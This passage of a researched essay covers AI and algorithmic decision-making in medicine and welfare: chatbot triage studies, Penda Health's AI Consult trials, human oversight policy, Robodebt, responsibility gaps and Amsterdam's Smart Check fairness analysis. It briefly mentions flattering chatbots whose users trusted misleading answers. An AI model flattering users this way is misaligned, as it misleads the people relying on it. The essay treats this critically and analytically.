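A second model that plays the patient is a cheaper substitute for human participants. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times. These simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%.

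The simulation was also of little use for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated patients' scores predicted people's choice of care only weakly and did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, whereas people varied. One likely reason is that all the simulated patients were the same model with the same instructions, so they described their symptoms in much the same way. Bean and colleagues therefore want developers to test medical chatbots with real users before release.

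### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Testing a system without its users can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and ask about them. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month with 39 scenarios. They wrote each one with and without clinical data such as laboratory results, then varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 1,248 prompts.

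Every prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The model had to answer from the message alone, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

News coverage focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions. The model underrated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers separately reported results for four other, more obvious emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), which the model recognised in all 128 answers. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17%.

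The asthma result is still alarming. In the version with clinical data, the patient's readings indicated that their breathing might soon fail, yet the model typically recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also erred in the other direction, advising people to see a doctor in 64.8% of its answers about problems they could safely monitor at home.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a publication for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested a similar objection on five other models in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They suspected that requiring models to choose a letter as their answer caused some of the errors, so they presented an asthma case 25 times with that requirement and 25 times without it. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2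 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

Across 17 scenarios, replacing the exam format with messages like those a patient might write raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. The improvement was much smaller than in the asthma experiment.

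In another check, which had the opposite result, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one version each of the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts on all five models. With the exam format, the models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 answers. When the researchers removed the format but kept the patient's question, running each prompt twice, only 4 of 20 answers clearly recommended emergency care. The numbers are small, but they show that letting models answer freely does not reliably prevent under-triage. Requiring a letter answer can produce false alarms in a test, but it doesn't explain all the errors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

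Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health itself, because it was unavailable in their region. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.2 used in the reply. Language models wrote the reply's 17 scenarios, and two of the five tested models graded the free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how safe the product is for consumers.

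Their criticism does not explain another of the original findings. In a scenario about a person who was thinking of suicide and had identified a method, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 conversations without clinical data, but in none where the prompt also included laboratory results and vital signs. Users who upload their medical records, as they are invited to do, might therefore be less likely to see the message.

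Neither study had real users, so neither measured how much of the model's advice would have reached a patient. The prompts contained neater descriptions than most people would write, which probably made the model perform better than it would in practice, but the studies also ruled out follow-up questions, which probably made it perform worse. Without a trial, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

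### AI Consult in Nairobi

People can do better with a model than without one if someone designs the work around it. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship provide most of the care. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to check their notes for mistakes. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

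Penda rebuilt the tool so that officers no longer had to ask it for advice. The new version runs on GPT-4o and checks the record in the background whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

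Many of the other changes came from watching officers work:

- Penda had tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it.
- Early versions had no green tick, so officers sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.
- The model raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, and Penda made it more lenient.
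- Officers' feedback helped Penda stop the model from recommending tests that its clinics could not do.

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. At first the alerts made almost no difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. During this period, an infant with low blood oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers could not establish whether the officer had seen the alerts, because they were not yet reliably visible.

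Penda then cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and began coaching officers. Experienced users at each clinic helped their colleagues, and managers showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with others. Some officers had been writing up visits after the patient had left to collect medicines, so Penda taught them to type during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

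Doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could have been chance. The model was the same throughout, but the software became faster at about the time the coaching began, so it is unclear from these figures whether the speed or the coaching helped more.

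These results call for caution, partly because OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it and write it up. The reviewers saw only the written records, so fuller notes may have made some care look better than it was, and two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. The median visit was also longer in the AI group, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

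Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer documented errors meant healthier patients. Their paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reports a randomised trial at Penda from April to July 2025, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

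Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. At some clinics, the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

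The officers' work did improve. Expert reviewers looked at 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Individual patients may have benefited too. In WNYC's report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

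Even so, officers didn't use much of the model's advice. The reviewers judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. In 71.6% of cases, the reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see what happened in routine care.

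Neither Penda study had a model make the decisions by itself. The studies can therefore show that officers do better with AI Consult than without it, but not how far the officers fall short of what GPT-4o could have done alone.

### Whether better models narrow the gap

The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. A newer model could help most with choosing the level of care, which the old models alone got right in only 56.3% of cases. The old models alone already scored 94.9% on naming conditions, so perfect medical knowledge would have added only about five points. Participants who used the models scored more than 60 points lower on that task than the models alone.

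A stronger model could plausibly recover some of those points if it were also better at conversation. It might ask when a headache began before giving advice, or say plainly which of two possible illnesses is the dangerous one. But higher scores on medical questions are not evidence that a model will do this. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o alone chose the right level of care 16 points more often than Llama 3, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on benchmarks will help real users.

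A stronger model can be less useful if it takes longer to answer. Penda recognised that reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did better on difficult health questions, but it chose GPT-4o because advice that arrives after the officer has moved on is likely to go unread. Penda's biggest measured improvement came from coaching and faster software, with no change of model.

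The most direct test would give the same scenarios to people using older models, people using newer models, and the models alone. A large Chinese trial comes close. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 participants who each judged one of 48 short cases, first unaided and then with a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or the reasoning model r1. The researchers also tested 33 doctors and the models alone on the same cases. Because participants answered twice, the data should show how often a model's advice led them to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration gives no results.

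## Workplaces, human oversight and responsibility

How much a tool such as AI Consult helps depends partly on how the workplace organises its work. Reinmund and colleagues have tried to list the ways a machine learning tool and a workplace can be mismatched. From December 2022 to May 2023, they followed an English social welfare organisation that was adding such a tool to its falls prevention programme for older people. The lead researcher observed the work for over 100 hours and held 53 interviews. The team then reviewed 22 earlier studies of tools in use and held five workshops, where 15 health and social care practitioners sorted the problems by the stage of work at which they tend to arise.

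### Eleven challenges at work

| Stage | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | A hospital changes a blood test, and the results no longer suit the model |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Nurses photograph eyes in rooms that are too bright, as in the Thai clinics |
| | Data restrictions | A health programme in India wants to find people excluded from care because of caste, but a record of caste could expose them to misuse of the data |
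| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff can see how a patient looks, and the model can't |
| | Mismatched objectives | Child welfare workers worry about immediate danger, while the tool predicts whether someone will refer the family again in the long run |
| | Decision point disconnect | The output never reaches the person who decides |
| Taking action | Insufficient causal information | Staff use a risk prediction to choose a remedy |
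| | Value conflicts | The evaluation of a tool for eye doctors starts a dispute about their right to disagree |
| Throughout | Disrupted workflows | A sepsis tool removes the need for staff to discuss a diagnosis face to face |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists can't tell why a tool's prediction differs from their own judgement |
| | Additional labour | Care workers have to collect and enter data for the tool |

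The falls programme was the example of insufficient causal information. Its tool predicted who was likely to fall and could show which facts about a person had contributed most to the prediction. Staff tried to work out from these facts which services the person needed. But a fact such as age can help predict a fall even though no service can change it, and staff needed to know what would prevent the fall.

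When a tool is designed for a different objective from the worker's, a worker who disregards it can look stubborn. If a caseworker ignores a low risk score because she thinks a child is in danger tonight, she and the score may both be right, because the score covers a different period. Reinmund and colleagues report that workers in this position rely on the tool selectively.

They describe three processes that produce these challenges:

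- **Determining design.** Managers and developers negotiate what the tool will do, and people far from the work may have the most say. A manager who wants to save money over several years may fix the prediction target before anyone asks the caseworkers.
- **Grappling with constraints.** The technology can't represent something that the work requires. This is Ackerman's explanation, and it covers the falls tool, whose developers had chosen facts that predicted falls and not ones that staff could act on.
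- **Deviating from scripts.** Designers imagine how people will use a tool, and people then use it in their own way. They adapt it to local habits, learn shortcuts from colleagues or rely on what they can see for themselves.

Ackerman and Selbst et al. both explain gaps by what designers can't build or fail to notice. The third process adds a cause they largely leave out, which is how people use a system in their work. For example, Penda's officers wrote up visits only after the patient had gone, and a more knowledgeable model would not have helped.

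Use and design are hard to separate completely. When staff rely on a visual cue that the model lacks, someone could equally blame the designers for leaving it out. Reinmund and colleagues accept that the challenges overlap and call their account of the processes provisional. They observed one programme, interviewed data scientists, managers, consultants and administrators there, and did not count how often each challenge occurs. Still, if some gaps appear only after people have adapted a tool to their work, nobody can find every gap by examining the design before release.

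### The case for human oversight

Departing from the script can also be a safeguard. Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop what a system does, and it depends on her doing so whenever the system is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

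The argument behind such policies has four premises:

1. The person has time to examine the case.
2. She has information with which to check the output.
3. She has the skill to tell a good output from a bad one.
4. She has the authority to disagree.

If all four hold, she should catch many of the system's mistakes. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them.

A law against solely automated decisions doesn't guarantee that people have enough time to review each case. Green points out that, read literally, such a law allows any nominal human involvement, so an agency can comply by having someone click to approve each output. An official who must approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. Careful use of a model can also take longer than working without one, as the longer visits at Penda suggest.

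Policymakers often propose that AI systems explain their outputs. In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones more. Making a model's workings visible also made people worse at detecting its errors. By contrast, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse, found that staff overrode many of its mistaken scores, plausibly because they knew things about the families that the scores left out. If so, independent information helps more than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

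People tend to defer to automated systems and check less carefully for themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias. They may fail to act because no alert appeared, or follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

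People also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to White defendants with the same score. People make both mistakes with language models. Penda's officers often ignored valid alerts, while users of flattering chatbots trusted misleading answers.

A little arithmetic shows why this skill matters so much. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share a of them right. A reviewer overturns a share h of its wrong decisions and a share f of its right ones. Together they get this share right:

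a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

A human reviewer improves on the system's accuracy only if h / f is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, h is the share of wrong decisions she overturns and f is the share of right decisions she overturns. With a system that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If she reviews 100 cases, corrects five of the ten errors and wrongly overturns ten of the 90 correct decisions, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A more accurate system is harder for a person to improve on. If it is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

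The formula gives all errors equal weight, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A reviewer who overturns ten correct decisions about sending a leaflet but prevents five wrongful arrests has done well, despite causing more errors than they prevented.

**Authority.** Judges have full authority to disagree with the system, and their record shows that authority doesn't protect people without the other three conditions. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. That gives reviewers a reason to disagree more often, whether or not the system is wrong.

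Courts have also been unclear about what the authority is for. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program's score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

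Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and he accepts that better arrangements could help. One promising method is to have people record their own judgement before they see the system's. The Allegheny result is also evidence that oversight can work. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone listen to their circumstances. Green recognises this, but argues that a person's presence can make a bad system look acceptable. He thinks officials who don't trust a system without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it.

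### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had supposedly reported too little income. The department removed most of the human checking and continued the scheme for years after warnings that its method was wrong. Robodebt did not use machine learning. The Royal Commission into the scheme described a rigid set of business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

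Recipients had to report what they earned each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office held income figures for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was higher, the department asked the person to prove the report was right, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

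Suppose Carla picks fruit for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in total, and claims no benefit while she works. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no income and gets a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under this example's simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150.

| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What the averaging implies |
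|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, Carla appears to owe $5,525, although she owes nothing. Her employer, the tax office and Carla all gave correct figures, and the software divided correctly. The false domain assumption is that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight all year and hid it would have the same yearly total as Carla but would owe the full $5,525. The yearly figure alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

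The Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many welfare recipients have casual or intermittent work. Students' incomes were also a problem for income averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as a researcher who reported to the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

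The department had used averaging before, but with more checks. Compliance officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and use legal powers to ask employers for information, according to the Commission's text as reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure, and the design provided for an automatic 10% penalty. Carla might have had to find old payslips, because the scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that officers had manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year. By late 2016 the department was sending over 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

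The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) repeats these figures and refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that the fault was there from the start and that officials had received warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, ministers received a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. By March,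 the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and omitted any mention of averaging. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued.

An outside check also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Cabinet and the Ombudsman both had the authority to object, but they lacked information, the second condition for oversight, partly because officials withheld it.

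A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer who could ring Carla's employer would probably have cleared her, but one who only approved the calculation would have seen nothing wrong with it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several go beyond adding a reviewer. It wanted the agency to consult frontline staff while designing programmes and to document the basis for its assumptions. It also wanted automated systems to have a clear route for appeals and rules that independent experts can inspect, and possibly a public body to audit the systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural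 causes.

### Blame in the wrong place, or nowhere

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the people who designed or bought it.

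Green's account of a wrongful arrest in Detroit fits this description. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The officers deserved some blame for investigating badly, but they hadn't made the decision to use such an unreliable tool.

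In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. If such behaviour causes harm, nobody can fairly be held responsible, even though a person who did the same thing would be.

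In a moral crumple zone, most of the blame falls on someone other than the person responsible, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed. The two call for different remedies, and a company has an interest in confusing them, because it is more comfortable to say that nobody could have predicted the harm than to admit buying the system despite knowing the risk. Robodebt contained no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the software followed fixed rules and anyone who knew them could have predicted Carla's debt by hand.

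Machine learning makes the argument harder to dismiss, but organisations can assign responsibility in advance. In the invented medical practices, the developer of the triage model can't predict which urgent message it will miss, but does know that it misses one in ten. Whoever decides to use the model knowing this accepts the risk and can answer for that decision, even without controlling each output. The practices could name a doctor who may switch the system off, make a manager responsible for having enough nurses to ring patients, and hold the developer to the stated error rate.

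The reply works better for compensation and the duty to explain than for guilt. A practice can agree to pay for every missed emergency without having done anything wrong, so Matthias could say that his gap in moral responsibility remains. The reply also assumes that someone knew the risk. If a model starts failing in a way that no test or monitoring could reasonably have detected, an agreement can settle who pays without making anyone culpable.

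Assigning responsibility badly can create a moral crumple zone. If a contract makes the nurse responsible for every message but gives her no time to read them, she can be blamed for errors she had no chance to catch. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists people's lack of power to act and the division of work into separate modules among the common barriers to responsible practice. Responsibility therefore has to go to people who can change the staffing, the software or the decision to use it.

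Green would place responsibility with the heads of agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its suitability in writing and provide experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and get the city council's consent. Checks on whether an institution is ready for a system can supply some of the evidence, and legal duties of oversight can make providing that evidence compulsory.

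Robodebt shows a weakness in this plan, because Cabinet approved the scheme based on a proposal that concealed how it worked. A written justification helps only if it is honest and reviewers can see the evidence behind it, though it would still leave a record of who had vouched for what. In 2021, the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement found little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These became the basis for a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled for up to A$548.5 million more, so no court decided that claim at trial.

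The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of the two for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but SBS reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

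## Ethical requirements that conflict or are unsettled

The officials who ran Robodebt continued the scheme after lawyers had warned them. Officials building a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam, by contrast, took almost every precaution that experts recommend, but they still could not make it fair. The problem was partly technical, but the people involved also disagreed about what fairness required, and some thought the city should not build the system at all.

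### Smart Check

The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam hoped to show that a city could do better, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by journalists at three news organisations.

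In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators while finding more applications with real errors. It also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

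Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that gave welfare applications a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

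The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If officials had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to be harsher on that group too. More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

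The city measured fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that all groups should bear equally.

The first model failed this test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

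The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened any link the model had learned between suspicion and features correlated with nationality. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the first model had also wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

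Changing the data can improve fairness measurements more than it improves outcomes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the usual fairness measures showed equality. Data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Caseworkers had treated these same groups worse. Investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding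 applications worth investigating.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The city had written down its goals before the pilot and then missed them, so calling this a gap does not depend on hindsight.

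Nobody has fully explained what went wrong. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live applications, because a far larger share of the training cases had been worth investigating. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the bias. With so few applications, some of the difference between groups may also be due to chance. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

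### Four ways to count errors

The first model seemed to treat different groups unfairly depending on which measure was used. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
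| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (the false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (the false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure in the table except the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, which was higher for Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant and a Dutch applicant under investigation could therefore both cite correct figures to support a complaint of unequal treatment.

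The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for developers, has a decision tree for choosing a measure. It separates systems that help the people they select from systems that may hurt them. For the second kind, it recommends comparing wrong flags. It also has developers ask whether they trust the labels before they use any measure based on errors. Amsterdam had reason to doubt its labels, and this doubt affects every row of the table except the share of people flagged.

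The table can also be used to calculate the base rates, meaning the share of each group worth investigating. Wrongly flagged people were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. People not worth investigating therefore made up 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% of the group, so the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate was about 47%. These rates describe officials' judgements about the tested sample, not the rate of fraud, which the city's council of welfare recipients put at only about 3% of applications.

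### The impossibility result

When groups have different base rates of an outcome, such as reoffending, some measures of fairness have to conflict. Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had reoffended.

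Her proof uses four quantities:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the model misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

They are related by an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR) comes from counting the wrong flags in two ways. Wrong flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group. Correct flags make up (1 − FNR) × p of the group, and there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so wrong flags also make up (1 − FNR) × p × (1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by 1 − p gives the identity.

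Amsterdam's first model missed about 41% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 56% of the Dutch ones. With those figures, the identity gives the false positive rates in the table:

- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 44%
- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 26%

Suppose the developers had brought the Dutch figures to the non-Dutch level, so that flags were equally reliable for both groups and the model found the same share of real cases in each. The Dutch false positive rate would be 0.89 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 26%, and the non-Dutch rate would still be 44%. This difference would come entirely from the base rates, and the developers could remove it only by making flags less reliable for one group or missing more of its real cases.

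The theorem rules out only removing all of these disparities together. Press accounts tend to overstate this result. Lighthouse Reports wrote that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, but a model could shrink or remove every disparity in the table. If it flagged 45% of each group and a third of those flags were wrong in both, it would wrongly flag 15% of each group. It would then treat the groups equally on the share flagged, the city's own measure and the false discovery rate. The false positive rates would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, which is half the original difference.

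The conflict arises only when base rates differ between groups and the model makes mistakes. In Chouldechova's version, a model that never flags anyone wrongly avoids the conflict even if it misses real cases. The conflict also concerns only exact equality of PPV, FPR and FNR across groups, which few organisations need.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each measure to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of values that meet this limit if the base rates are less than 20 points apart, especially when both are near 50%. Amsterdam's base rates were 13 points apart and close to 50%. For example, a model could be correct in 67% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants and 62% of its flags on Dutch applicants, and find 35% and 40% of the real cases in those groups. Its false positive rates would then be about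 26% and 22%. This model would flag only about three in ten applicants in each group, far fewer non-Dutch applicants than the first model did, and it would miss more real cases.

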